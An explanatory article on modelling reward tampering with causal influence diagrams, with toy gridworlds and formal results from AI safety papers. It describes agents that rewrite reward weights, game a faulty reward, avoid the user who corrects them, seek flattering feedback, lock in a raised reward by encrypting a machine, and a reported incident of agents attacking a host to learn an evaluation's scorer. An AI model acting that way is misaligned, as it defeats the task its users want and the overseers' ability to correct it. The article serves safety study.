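# How to draw the reward process in a causal influence diagram

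## The reward process and how to read an influence diagram

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, at each step. Training pushes it towards the actions that bring the most reward over a whole run, or episode. A causal influence diagram is a graph of this situation, with a node for each thing that can vary, an arrow wherever one thing affects another, and special marks for the agent's choices and its rewards. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to study reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

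A robot's task is to move diamonds into a marked corner of a warehouse. A program on a computer in the same building calculates the robot's reward from a camera's view of the floor, and a user comes by occasionally to correct the program when it rewards the wrong things. The program, camera and user together form the reward process, and all of them are part of the world the robot acts on. A capable enough robot could increase its reward without moving any diamonds by rewriting the program, taping a photograph of diamonds over the lens, or avoiding the user so that a mistake in its favour goes uncorrected.

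The robot could also collect undeserved reward without touching any of this. Suppose the program pays one point whenever a diamond crosses the line into the corner. The robot then earns more by carrying the same diamond in and out all day than by delivering every diamond and stopping. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, follow earlier work in calling this reward gaming. In gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the objective, whereas tampering changes the objective itself. A promising remedy for gaming is to let the user keep correcting the reward function, but this gives the agent one more thing to tamper with.

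The boundary is less clear than the warehouse example suggests. A user who corrects the reward program also changes the objective, and nobody calls that tampering. The 2021 revision of the same paper also counts fooling the reward program's sensors as a kind of gaming, because the program stays intact and only receives false information. A diagram can show that an action can affect the reward program, but whether that is tampering depends on what the designer intended. The analyst therefore has to state beside the graph which influences on the reward process are improper.

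### Nodes, arrows and policies

An example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the notation. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to make a user fitter. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity and has only the step count from a fitness tracker.

The diagram has four nodes. Physical activity and step count are chance nodes, which stand for events the agent does not choose. The recommendation is a decision node. Fitness is a utility node, whose value must be a real number. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximizes the expected value of their sum. In the reward tampering papers, chance nodes are circles, decision nodes are squares and utility nodes are diamonds, though other shapes appear in other papers.

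Solid arrows represent causal influence. Here they run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. Each chance or utility node X has a conditional distribution P(X = x | Pa_X), where Pa_X denotes the parents of X, the nodes with an arrow into it. The distribution gives the probability of each value of X given the values of its parents.

The dotted arrow from step count to recommendation is an information link, which means the agent can observe the step count when it chooses a recommendation. A decision node has no distribution until the agent supplies a policy π(A | Pa_A), which gives the probability of each action A for each combination of observed values Pa_A. The policy can depend only on those values. Since no dotted arrow runs from physical activity to the recommendation, a policy that recommends more food on active days must use the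 step count.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the graph from the model, which is the graph together with all its distributions. In the graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, but doesn't specify how strongly. A missing arrow means that X has no direct effect on Y. The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a node back to itself, so anything that changes during an episode needs a separate node for each time step.

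### The three-step decision process

Reward diagrams build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and action. The diagrams usually show three time steps, which Everitt and Hutter found enough to show how an early action affects later ones while keeping the diagram readable at a glance.

The states are S_1, S_2 and S_3, the actions A_1 and A_2, and the rewards R_1, R_2 and R_3. Solid arrows lead from S_1 and A_1 to S_2, from S_2 and A_2 to S_3, and from each state to the reward at the same step. There is no A_3, because the episode ends before it could affect anything. If the agent knows how the world works and what earns reward, it needs only two information links, from S_1 to A_1 and from S_2 to A_2, because once it knows the current state, knowing the past as well would not help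 it choose an action.

Usually the agent does not know these things at the outset. The analyst then adds two chance nodes for what is unknown, Θ^T for the workings of the world and Θ^R for the reward function. The reward becomes

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R).

R is a formula with a blank in it, and the reward parameter Θ^R fills the blank. Once Θ^R has a value, what remains is an ordinary reward function that gives each state a number. No information link leaves Θ^T or Θ^R, which is how the drawing expresses the agent's ignorance of them. The agent can still learn about them from what happens, so the later action now needs information links from earlier states, actions and rewards as well, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain. The whole diagram then looks like this:

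| Node | Type | Arrows into it | What fixes its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_1 | chance | none | a starting distribution |
| S_2, S_3 | chance | previous state, previous action, Θ^T | the transition function T |
| Θ^T, Θ^R | chance, unobserved | none | a prior distribution for each |
| A_1, A_2 | decision | dotted links from the states, rewards and actions observed so far | the agent's policy |
| R_1, R_2, R_3 | utility | state of the same step, Θ^R | R(S_t; Θ^R) |

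The running example in both versions of the reward tampering paper is a toy version of the warehouse. The agent moves about a grid and pushes objects, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The basic grid holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area, and the reward at time t is

R_t = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

The state S_t records where everything lies, and the action A_t is a move. The reward parameter is a pair of weights, +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock there. With one diamond on the grid, the reward at any step is at most 1, and a single rock in the goal area beside the diamond brings it back to 0. The agent receives the reward at every step, so a diamond that reaches the goal area early is counted many times. If the signs were swapped, the same formula would describe an agent that collects rocks.

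No arrows point to Θ^R in this diagram. By leaving them out, the analyst assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout the episode and that the agent cannot influence it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues observe that this assumption can fail, since some physical system computes the reward function and an agent may be able to modify that system. The fix is to give the reward parameter one node per time step.

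The diagram usually describes both the world and the agent's model of the world. This assumes that the agent understands which variables affect which, but not that it knows everything, since the unobserved parameters represent what it has yet to learn. The reward nodes need not correspond to anything the agent receives after training. Engineers often freeze a trained policy and deploy it without a reward signal. The policy still acts as if it were maximizing the reward from its training, and the diagram is useful as long as that description predicts its behavior.

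### Two reading rules

An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its reward. In an influence diagram, a node can affect only the nodes downstream of it. A node can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from an action to a reward, a condition called the path rule.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance lies on a path from the decision to the results. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their recent paper, but the decision can't change the reviews, and the reviews don't affect the test results. Apart from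 the decision itself, only attendance and the results are on such a path.

An earlier definition did not require the agent to be able to influence the node. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked only whether the agent would gain if it could set the node at will. Carey and colleagues object that by this standard a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so. In an analysis of tampering, the earlier definition includes every part of the reward process that would be worth controlling, whereas the path rule keeps only those that some action can reach.

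In the three-step diagram, the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2 makes the second state a possible instrumental goal. This is intended, because the task is to push diamonds into the goal area. No path leads from an action to Θ^R, so tampering with the reward function cannot be an instrumental goal here. But the analyst assumed that actions cannot affect the reward function when drawing the diagram, so the diagram is not evidence that this assumption is true.

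Some paths run through a later action of the same agent. Suppose the robot can switch on a lamp at step 1, and let O be what it sees at step 2. The path is A_1 → O ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3, where the dotted arrow is an information link. The lamp affects the reward only through the robot's later action. Since the robot chooses A_2 itself, it gains nothing from making the picture show more diamonds, but it may gain a good deal from a picture that reveals more about where the diamond is. By the information rule, if every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to gain information.

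Adding one arrow can change that conclusion. If the reward program also takes the picture O as input, a second path runs from O directly to a reward without passing through A_2, and the robot may now have a reason to falsify what the camera shows. The exemption covers only paths through the agent's own action, not paths through the user's or another agent's, because steering somebody else's choice is a way of controlling the outcome.

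Before looking for paths, the analyst can delete an information link if an optimal policy can ignore the observation it provides. Suppose the calorie example also includes an estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count alone. A system that already has the step count learns nothing from the estimate, so the analyst can delete the estimate's information link. A graphical test called d-separation finds such links by checking whether the agent's other observations already block every route by which a node could provide information about a reward that the agent can affect.

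Everitt and Hutter first used the term "tampering incentive" for any case in which the agent can reach a node that has a path to a reward that doesn't pass through the agent's own actions. Taken literally, this includes pushing a diamond into the goal area. The 2021 version uses the term "instrumental goals" instead, and the analyst has to decide which of these goals are improper.

### What the graphical criterion proves

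Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the path rule an exact form and a proof. They start from a thought experiment. An agent follows an optimal policy for its one decision D. Now imagine that it had chosen d instead, but that the switch affects only a single node X: X takes the value it would have had under d, and the rest of the world proceeds as if nothing had changed except X. Write U for the total utility in the ordinary case and U_{X_d} for the total utility in the imagined one. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation pa that the agent might observe, every optimal policy gives

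E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some alternative d. Put less formally, the influence of the decision on X would matter to the agent even if it could be separated from everything else the decision does.

The theorem states that a single-decision diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. "Admits" means at least one choice of distributions for that graph produces the incentive.

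If no path leads from D to X, changing D does not change X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not change the utility. In either case, U_{X_d} equals U, whatever numbers the analyst puts into the graph. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, provided the arrows are right.

Conversely, the longer version of *Agent Incentives* (2021) constructs a model in which every node on the path copies the node before it and everything off the path is zero. The agent chooses between 0 and 1, the utility node receives a copy of that choice, and the best policy is to choose 1. If X is given the value it would have had under the choice 0, the utility drops from 1 to 0, so the incentive exists in that model. Another model with the same arrows may contain no incentive. For example, the 2021 version of the reward tampering paper describes a reward function that already gives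 the maximum reward to every state, so the agent gains nothing by altering it. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but to find out whether it is present, the analyst has to fill in distributions and compute what the best policy does.

The asymmetry is useful in design. *Agent Incentives* gives an example in which an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and receives utility for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the graph admits an incentive to shift opinions. More emotional users, for instance, may be easier to predict. The paper proposes instead rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. No path then leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so no choice of numbers can create that incentive. This guarantee holds only if the diagram is accurate.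 If the click predictor reflects the effect of earlier posts on the user, the real system has a causal link that the diagram omits.

All of this concerns diagrams with one decision node. The three-step diagram has two, and longer episodes have more, so the theorem does not cover reward diagrams as analysts draw them. Everitt and Hutter's reading rules summarize an analysis by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who also worked with single decisions and announced a second part on several decisions and several agents. *Agent Incentives*, two years later, is still limited to one decision.

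The analyst can get around this by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or by assuming a fixed policy for the later actions. Under the second option, A_2 becomes a chance node, its dotted links become solid arrows, and A_1 is the only decision left. The theorem then applies, but its answer holds only for the assumed policy. It also no longer separates information from control, since a path through A_2 now looks like any other path. The information rule is useful here only when there is more than one decision, because a node that the agent first influences and later observes must have an action before it and another after it.

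When there are several decisions, the theorem can still rule out an incentive, but it can no longer guarantee that one is possible. The same short argument shows the first part. Under any fixed policy for all the decisions, with the dotted links counted as arrows, A_1 cannot change a reward by way of X if no path leads from A_1 through X to a reward. The second part fails in a diagram whose only arrows are A_1 → X ⇢ A_2 → U. A path runs from A_1 through X to the utility node, but the agent can pick the best A_2 and ignore X whatever the distributions are, so no model of this graph contains an incentive on X. Deleting the useless link from X to A_2 removes the false alarm here, but *Agent Incentives* contains no proof that such pruning always suffices. For an analyst of reward tampering, a missing path is therefore still dependable evidence against an incentive, while a path that is present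 is somewhat weaker evidence for one than the theorem suggests.

A smaller mismatch is that *Agent Incentives* defines utility nodes as having no outgoing arrows, while an agent that learns from its rewards needs information links from those nodes. An analyst who wants to apply the theorem can easily fix this by putting the reward in a chance node, drawing the information links from there, and adding a utility node that copies the reward's value.

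Other limits apply with any number of decisions. The graph does not show the relative strength of incentives, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to draw. A particular trained system's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance, not only on its incentives. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because incentives indicate where behaviour tends as agents become more capable. The path condition does have support from work that uses a different definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy and arrives at the same graphical criterion.

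### How the notation developed

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), the earliest version of this analysis, uses plain causal graphs without decision nodes. An action is an ordinary node determined by the agent's policy and history. The policy also has a node at each time step, and earlier actions can corrupt it. The agent's objective is in a separate equation, so the graph alone shows how an action changes the agent later, but not what the agent would gain by it.

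The 2019 paper, which supersedes that report, switched to influence diagrams so that one picture shows the choices, influences and rewards. It divided reward tampering into three types, depending on whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. The 2021 version has two types because it treats tampering with feedback as tampering with the reward function, so the two versions draw some of the same situations differently.

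The 2021 version also said that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

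## Drawing the reward function as a node at each time step

A model of an agent that can alter its reward program has to let the reward parameter change during the episode. The simplest way to do this is to treat the reward program as part of the world. The full state, S̄_t, then includes everything the agent's actions can affect, from the positions of the rocks to the numbers stored in the reward computer. An ordinary Markov decision process can describe how S̄_t changes, and the reward is a fixed function of S̄_t.

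Such a model can predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't show whether the agent is tampering, as Everitt and Hutter point out in the 2021 version of their paper. For example, a robot might press a switch that makes each rock in the goal area earn a point instead of losing one. The robot has tampered if the switch changes a number in the reward program, but it has found a good way to do its job if the switch starts a machine that turns rocks into something the user values. Both situations can have the same states, transition probabilities and rewards, so one Markov decision process describes both.

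The reward formula for the grid has the same ambiguity once its weights can change:

R_t = Θ^R_diamond × (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock × (number of rocks in the goal area).

Each term is a product of two numbers, and the agent may be able to change either. The weight of a rock and the number of rocks are both entries in the full state, which doesn't indicate which is the standard and which is the thing being judged by it. The analyst has to supply that distinction.

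### Splitting the state

Everitt and Hutter supply it by dividing the full state into two parts:

S̄_t = (S_t, Θ^R_t).

The proper state S_t contains the facts the task is about, such as where the robot and the objects are. The reward parameter Θ^R_t determines the reward function at time t. The agent receives the observed reward, R(S_t; Θ^R_t).

The analyst has some choice in how to divide the state between S_t and Θ^R_t. In the warehouse, the door to the computer room belongs in S_t, because opening it doesn't change the reward for any arrangement of diamonds and rocks. The weights stored on the computer belong in Θ^R_t. To decide where an item belongs, the analyst can hold the arrangement fixed and ask whether changing the item would change the reward. This test assumes that the program receives the correct arrangement, which a real camera may not guarantee.

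The 2021 version also has a node Θ^R_* for the intended reward function, the one that would reward the task the designer wants. The implemented reward function then changes from step to step according to

P(Θ^R_{t+1} | Θ^R_t, Θ^R_*, S_t, A_t).

Each item after the bar is a parent of Θ^R_{t+1} in the graph. The old reward function is a parent because the program usually stays the same, and the intended one is a parent because a user who knows what they want may correct the program. The state and action are parents because the robot may reach the computer or the user. The first implemented function, Θ^R_1, has only Θ^R_* as a parent because the designer tries to write down what they want and may get it wrong.

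| Node | Arrows into it | What it stands for in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^R_* | none | the weights the user wants |
| Θ^R_1 | Θ^R_* | the weights at the start |
| S_2 | S_1, A_1 | where the agent and objects are after one move |
| Θ^R_2 | Θ^R_1, Θ^R_*, S_1, A_1 | the weights after any change |
| R_2 | S_2, Θ^R_2 | the observed reward |
| A_2 | dotted links from S_2 and Θ^R_2 | the next move |

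The table has no row for the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ^R_*), because the agent does not maximize it. An analyst can add it as a chance node. Drawing it as a utility node would represent an agent that already pursues what the user wants.

Leaving out parents of Θ^R_{t+1} can rule out tampering with the reward function by assumption. When the appendix of the 2021 version combines all the paper's models, it lists only Θ^R_t and Θ^R_* as parents of the next reward function. Taken literally, this list gives the agent no way to affect the reward function.

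An earlier model, from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), goes to the other extreme. It treats each action as a pair consisting of a move in the world and the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers that the interface also accepts a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. In this model, A_t alone determines the next objective, and the agent can make any change at any time. Everitt and colleagues accept that this overestimates what agents can do, because a proof that even such an agent refrains from modifying itself also covers less capable ones. The update distribution above allows weaker influence, such as an action that changes the reward function only in certain places or only with some probability.

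### Wanted and unwanted paths

The first action can now affect the reward that follows it in two ways. The agent can move a diamond, which the program rewards (A_1 → S_2 → R_2), or it can change what the program rewards (A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2). *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about the 2019 paper, shows the paths through the state in green, as the intended way to earn reward, and the paths through the reward parameter in red.

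With three time steps, some paths pass through both a state node and a reward parameter node. Suppose the agent steps onto a tile that changes a reward weight one step later. Its new position is part of S_2, so the path is A_1 → S_2 → Θ^R_3 → R_3. An analyst who stopped at the first state node would mistake this for ordinary work. It is safer to follow each path all the way to the reward and check it for reward parameters.

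Separate nodes also distinguish changing the reward function from keeping it changed. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that finds a variable in the computer's memory that almost perfectly tracks its own reward. It raises the variable, then encrypts the machine with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. Raising the variable changes Θ^R_2, and the effect reaches R_3 along the path Θ^R_2 → Θ^R_3 → R_3. The encryption is a later action that protects Θ^R_3 and its successors from being changed back.

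The split also lets us rate a state by a reward function from another time. Suppose the rock weight is −1 at step 1 and +1 at step 3, when all three rocks and the diamond are in the goal area. The step 3 function gives this state R(S_3; Θ^R_3) = 4, but the step 1 function gives it R(S_3; Θ^R_1) = −2. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a similar point about people whose preferences an AI system can influence. On one reading, putting the changing parameter into the state and using a single reward function means rating every step by the preferences held at that step. That may be the right choice, but the usual formalism has no notation for the alternatives. A designer who wants the agent to plan with its current reward function needs one of those alternatives.

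### The standard agent on the grid

The 2019 version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid makes tampering possible by adding two tiles, one for Θ^R_diamond and one for Θ^R_rock. When the agent stands on a tile, the corresponding weight switches between −1 and +1. The weights start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which is what the user wants.

A standard agent's expected total reward includes the rewards it would receive after the weights change. Its best plan on this grid is therefore to switch the rock weight to +1 and fill the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. If all four objects fit, the agent collects 4 points per step, instead of the 1 it would get for delivering only the diamond. The full goal area is worth 1 − 3 = −2 under the intended reward function.

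Once the diamond is in the goal area, the agent collects 1 point per step without having to do anything else. It can walk to the rock tile without losing any reward, because the rock weight has no effect while there are no rocks in the goal area. If it then switches the weight and pushes in a single rock, its reward rises to 2 points per step. As long as the episode leaves enough time for this and a rock is within reach, the path through the reward parameter represents a real incentive to tamper.

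The agent doesn't need to understand that the tile belongs to its reward program. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that learns to predict rewards from experience and happens to walk over the tiles a few times. A good predictor will learn that certain tiles come before higher rewards, and the agent will start to prefer plans that use them. The arrow from action to program is also realistic outside a toy grid. In some versions of *Super Mario*, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and that code could in principle redefine the score.

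The plan the agent chooses depends on what the reward parameter can express. The blog post by Everitt and colleagues uses a variant in which words on the grid form a rule for which object earns reward, and the agent can push the words around. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the best plan is to push the word and then collect rocks instead of diamonds. A standard agent trained there quickly discovered this plan. An agent that followed the current rule collected less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. The graph is the same as for the tiles, although the tampering agent there collects everything, while the one here leaves the diamonds behind.

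Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested another variant, in which a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. They trained a common deep learning agent for 10,000 steps without the switch and then for another 10,000 with it. Across ten runs, the agent ended up exploiting the switch, even though its earlier training had rewarded only the intended task. The experiment also shows why the analyst should keep Θ^R_t and S_t as separate nodes after tampering. Once the agent has pushed a rock into the goal area, it cannot get the rock out, so resetting the switch would restore Θ^R_t but leave the damage in S_t.

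A more direct test of the added arrow is to run the same agents with and without a way to tamper. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents with a bounded reward, modelled on a need that can be satisfied, solved a grid puzzle called DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without a tamper action and in 2 of 80 with it, using the same random seeds. On a second puzzle, adding the tamper action reduced successes from 20 of 20 to none, where the experimenters had expected 6 successes. Because the reward is unusual, these exact rates are a poor guide to other agents, but the paired runs show how much one extra action can change the behaviour of agents that could otherwise do the task.

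### When the user can correct the reward function

In the first tile grid, the agent has no good reason to change the weights, since they are right from the start. Real reward functions often start out wrong, so in the 2021 version the implemented weights do not match the intended ones at first. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the implemented weights. The tiles still work as before.

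Suppose the weights start out reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent has time to move everything and the goal area has room, its main options are these:

| What the agent does first | Weights afterwards (diamond, rock) | What it then collects | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the weights alone | −1, +1 | three rocks | 3 | −3 |
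| visits the user | +1, −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| steps on the diamond tile | +1, +1 | everything | 4 | −2 |

The standard agent again sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. Removing the tiles wouldn't make it visit the user, because it earns 3 points per step from the faulty program and would earn only 1 from the corrected one.

In the graph, visiting the user and stepping on a tile both appear as the agent's actions influencing the reward parameter, which then influences the reward. In 2019 the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2 stood for tampering, but now it also stands for legitimate correction. The analyst can no longer tell from the graph alone which one the agent has an incentive to cause.

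Some of the missing information is in the conditional distribution. On this grid the update rule is:

- if the agent visits the user, Θ^R_{t+1} = Θ^R_*;
- if the agent stands on a tile, Θ^R_{t+1} is Θ^R_t with that weight reversed;
- otherwise, Θ^R_{t+1} = Θ^R_t.

An analyst can hold the state, the action and the old weights fixed and vary what the user wants. The new weights then vary with the user's wishes if the agent has visited the user, but not if it has stepped on a tile. The graph has an arrow from Θ^R_* to Θ^R_{t+1} in both cases, because an arrow marks only a possible influence. The test can give the wrong answer when the agent misleads the user, since the new weights may still depend partly on what the user wants. Drawing the user's feedback as a separate node makes that case easier to examine.

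The definition of tampering changes along with the grid. The 2019 definition counts any usable incentive for control as a tampering incentive, which gives the right answer for Θ^R_2 in the first grid. In the corrected grid, it would also count an agent as tampering if it goes to the user because the user's correction will raise its reward. Everitt and Hutter write in the 2019 paper that the source of a change distinguishes tampering from user correction and from accidents, but their graphical definition omits the source.

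The 2021 version defines tampering with the reward function as breaking "intended-RF conditions", where RF stands for reward function. These are the designer's statements of what may properly influence the implemented reward function. Under this definition, correcting the reward function need not count as tampering.

Whether an agent's behavior violates the designer's conditions depends on how they are worded. Starting from the reversed weights, the agent could step once on each tile and restore the weights the user wants without visiting the user. This is tampering if the condition is that only the user may change the weights, even though the result is exactly right, but it is a repair if the condition is that the implemented weights should match the intended ones. An agent that keeps away from the user doesn't change the weights, so it respects the rule that only the user may change them,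 but it breaks a rule that the user must be able to correct them.

The amount of harm doesn't distinguish tampering from obeying a faulty program either. In the table, the agent that tampers by stepping on the diamond tile leaves the user with −2 per step, while the agent that obeys the faulty program leaves the user with −3. The tampering agent does less harm here because its change happens to make diamonds valuable again.

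### Three arrows the diagram leaves out

The diagram also depends on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which lets the analyst leave out an arrow. The 2021 version states these assumptions separately.

#### The reward function is private

A private reward function has no effect on the proper state. The diagram has no arrow from Θ^R_t to S_{t+1}, which means that

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, Θ^R_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

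This holds exactly on the grid, where the weights determine what a rock is worth but don't move any rocks. Everitt and Hutter think it also holds at least approximately in more realistic cases, such as the automated system administrator.

The assumption can fail when others can read the agent's reward function and respond to it. Game theorists study an extreme form of this in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a theorem of mathematical logic to show that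 two FairBots will cooperate.

An agent that cares only about its own winnings would defect against FairBot, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well. If the agent first rewrites its reward function so that it prefers to cooperate, and FairBot can prove that the agent will act on this preference, both cooperate. The agent is then better off even by its old reward function. The omitted arrow is Θ^R_2 → S_3, which creates the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → S_3 → R_3.

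This path matters even for an agent that judges future states by its present reward function, because the change in Θ^R_2 leads to a state that also scores higher under the present function. Again, whether the agent has tampered depends on the designer's conditions. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent may need to change its reward function to make good contracts in such games, and that the user might welcome the change.

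Others may also respond to changes that don't affect the agent's behaviour. Another program in the same literature, IsMeBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so if someone adds a comment to the code of one of two copies, the other defects. An analyst who expects others to read the reward program therefore has to consider whether they respond to what it rewards or to its exact text.

A reward function can affect the state even when no game is involved. A supervisor who sees that the robot's program rewards rocks may lock the warehouse. A program that needs a lot of computation may drain the battery the robot also needs for its motors. In both cases, altering the reward function changes what the robot can do next.

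#### The reward function is uninformative about transitions

The unobserved parameter Θ^T represents how the agent's world works, which the agent may not know. The second assumption is that the reward function provides no information about Θ^T, so the diagram has no arrow from Θ^T to Θ^R_t.

This fails if the user knows something about the world that the robot doesn't, and that knowledge affects how the user corrects the program. Suppose the floor in one corner of the goal area is weak, and diamonds delivered there fall through. A user who knows this may change the program to give no reward for deliveries to that corner. A robot that reads the new program can infer that something is wrong with the floor.

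The arrow Θ^T → Θ^R_2 makes the reward parameter useful as evidence. The relevant path is A_1 → Θ^R_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3. If the assumption holds, knowing the new weights doesn't help a robot that judges every outcome by its original reward function choose A_2, so the analyst can delete the link Θ^R_2 ⇢ A_2, which breaks the path. If the user's corrections contain information about the floor, the link has to stay. The robot may then have a reason to seek out a correction, or to avoid overwriting one, in order to learn from it. By the information rule, this is its only reason to influence the new weights.

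Everitt and colleagues used an earlier version of these assumptions, which they called modification independence, in their 2016 paper on self-modification. Its first part requires that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next do not depend on which modifications it has made. In that model, only the agent writes new utility functions, so it learns nothing new from reading one. If the user can also change the reward function, the analyst has to consider what the agent can learn from the user's changes as well as what those changes cause.

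#### The reward function is state-based

Modification independence also requires that the utility function not depend on the modifications. The third assumption in the 2021 version plays the same role. A state-based reward function assigns reward based on the proper state, not on what the reward function is.

The reward parameter still has an arrow to the reward at the same step, because it determines how the program rates S_t. The assumption excludes a further role, in which one reward function rates another. To see the difference, write R_2^1 for the reward that the function from step 1 would give at step 2. If that function is state-based, then

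R_2^1 = R(S_2; Θ^R_1),

and the agent cannot affect R_2^1 by changing Θ^R_2 during the first step.

If the designer tries to prevent tampering by subtracting 5 points whenever the current weights differ from the original ones, the function from step 1 depends on Θ^R_2 as well as S_2, which adds the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2^1 to the diagram. An agent that plans with its original function then has a new reason to prevent any change to the weights, including changes by the user. In the 2021 grid, the weights start out wrong, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to avoid the only person who can correct them.

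The 2016 paper gives another reason against punishing all self-modification. Some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster while it behaves almost exactly as before. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows these changes and forbids all others.

A penalty for standing on a tile does satisfy the state-based assumption, because the agent's position is part of S_t. Everitt and Hutter suggest it to keep an agent off the tiles, and it leaves the agent free to visit the user. On the grid the designer knows where the tiles are, but in a larger environment they would have to identify every place and action that could alter the reward program. Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether anyone can specify such a reward function robustly.

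## Drawing user feedback and the reward model it trains

A user can correct a reward program without editing its weights directly. They can rate what the robot has done, say which of two attempts they preferred, or demonstrate the task, and a learning procedure then infers a reward function from these responses. Researchers call this reward modeling. It also gives the robot another way to interfere, because even if it cannot reach the computer, it may still be able to influence who rates it and when.

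In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter give the user's responses a node of their own at each time step. The feedback node D_t is a chance node with the distribution P(D_t | S_t, Θ^R_*). The state is a parent because the response depends on what has happened and who is there to respond, and the intended reward function is a parent because it depends on what the user wants. D_t can also be empty, written ∅, when nobody responds. The reward model RM then turns all the feedback so far into a reward parameter:

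Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t), or RM(D_{1:t}) for short.

| Node | Arrows into it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^R_* | none | what the user wants |
| D_1 | S_1, Θ^R_* | the user's first response |
| D_2 | S_2, Θ^R_* | the response at step 2 |
| Θ^R_2 | D_1, D_2 | the reward function learned so far |
| R_2 | S_2, Θ^R_2 | the observed reward |
| A_2 | dotted links from S_2, D_1 and D_2 | the next action |

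The main 2019 diagram omits Θ^R_t and has arrows directly from the feedback to the rewards, which gives the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2. Suppose the robot drives up to a visitor who praises everything. The move changes the state, the state determines whose feedback the reward model receives, and that feedback changes the reward. Since the reward model uses all past feedback, D_2 also affects R_3 and every later reward.

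A diagram with only a reward-parameter node compresses this chain into a single arrow, so a robot that rewrites the reward program looks the same as one that seeks out a flattering visitor. Adding the feedback node D_2 shows that the second robot leaves the learning procedure intact and interferes with the feedback, which a lock on the computer room would not prevent. D_2 can also represent missing feedback. If a robot avoids its user, D_2 is empty and a faulty reward function stays in force.

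This drawing assumes that the agent can change the reward function only through feedback. If the agent might also change the program itself, the diagram needs arrows from the previous state and action to Θ^R_t.

The timing of the arrows is another choice. Everitt and colleagues, in their comparison of safety frameworks, let the reward at step t depend only on feedback from earlier steps, and let the feedback at each step depend on all the states and actions so far. D_2 then can't affect any reward before R_3, so the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2 disappears. There is now a path A_1 → D_1 → R_2 instead, because the user may be rating the first action itself. The right version depends on what users see and how soon the reward model learns from their ratings.

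### An expert and a fool

An appendix to the 2019 version contains a complete numerical example of feedback tampering. The agent has four possible actions: take a rock, try for a diamond, ask an expert, or ask a fool. The state records the result of the last action. As usual there are three states and two actions, with these distributions:

- The user wants rocks or diamonds, each with probability 0.5.
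- The agent starts the episode with the expert.
- Taking a rock always succeeds. An attempt at a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25 and otherwise brings nothing.
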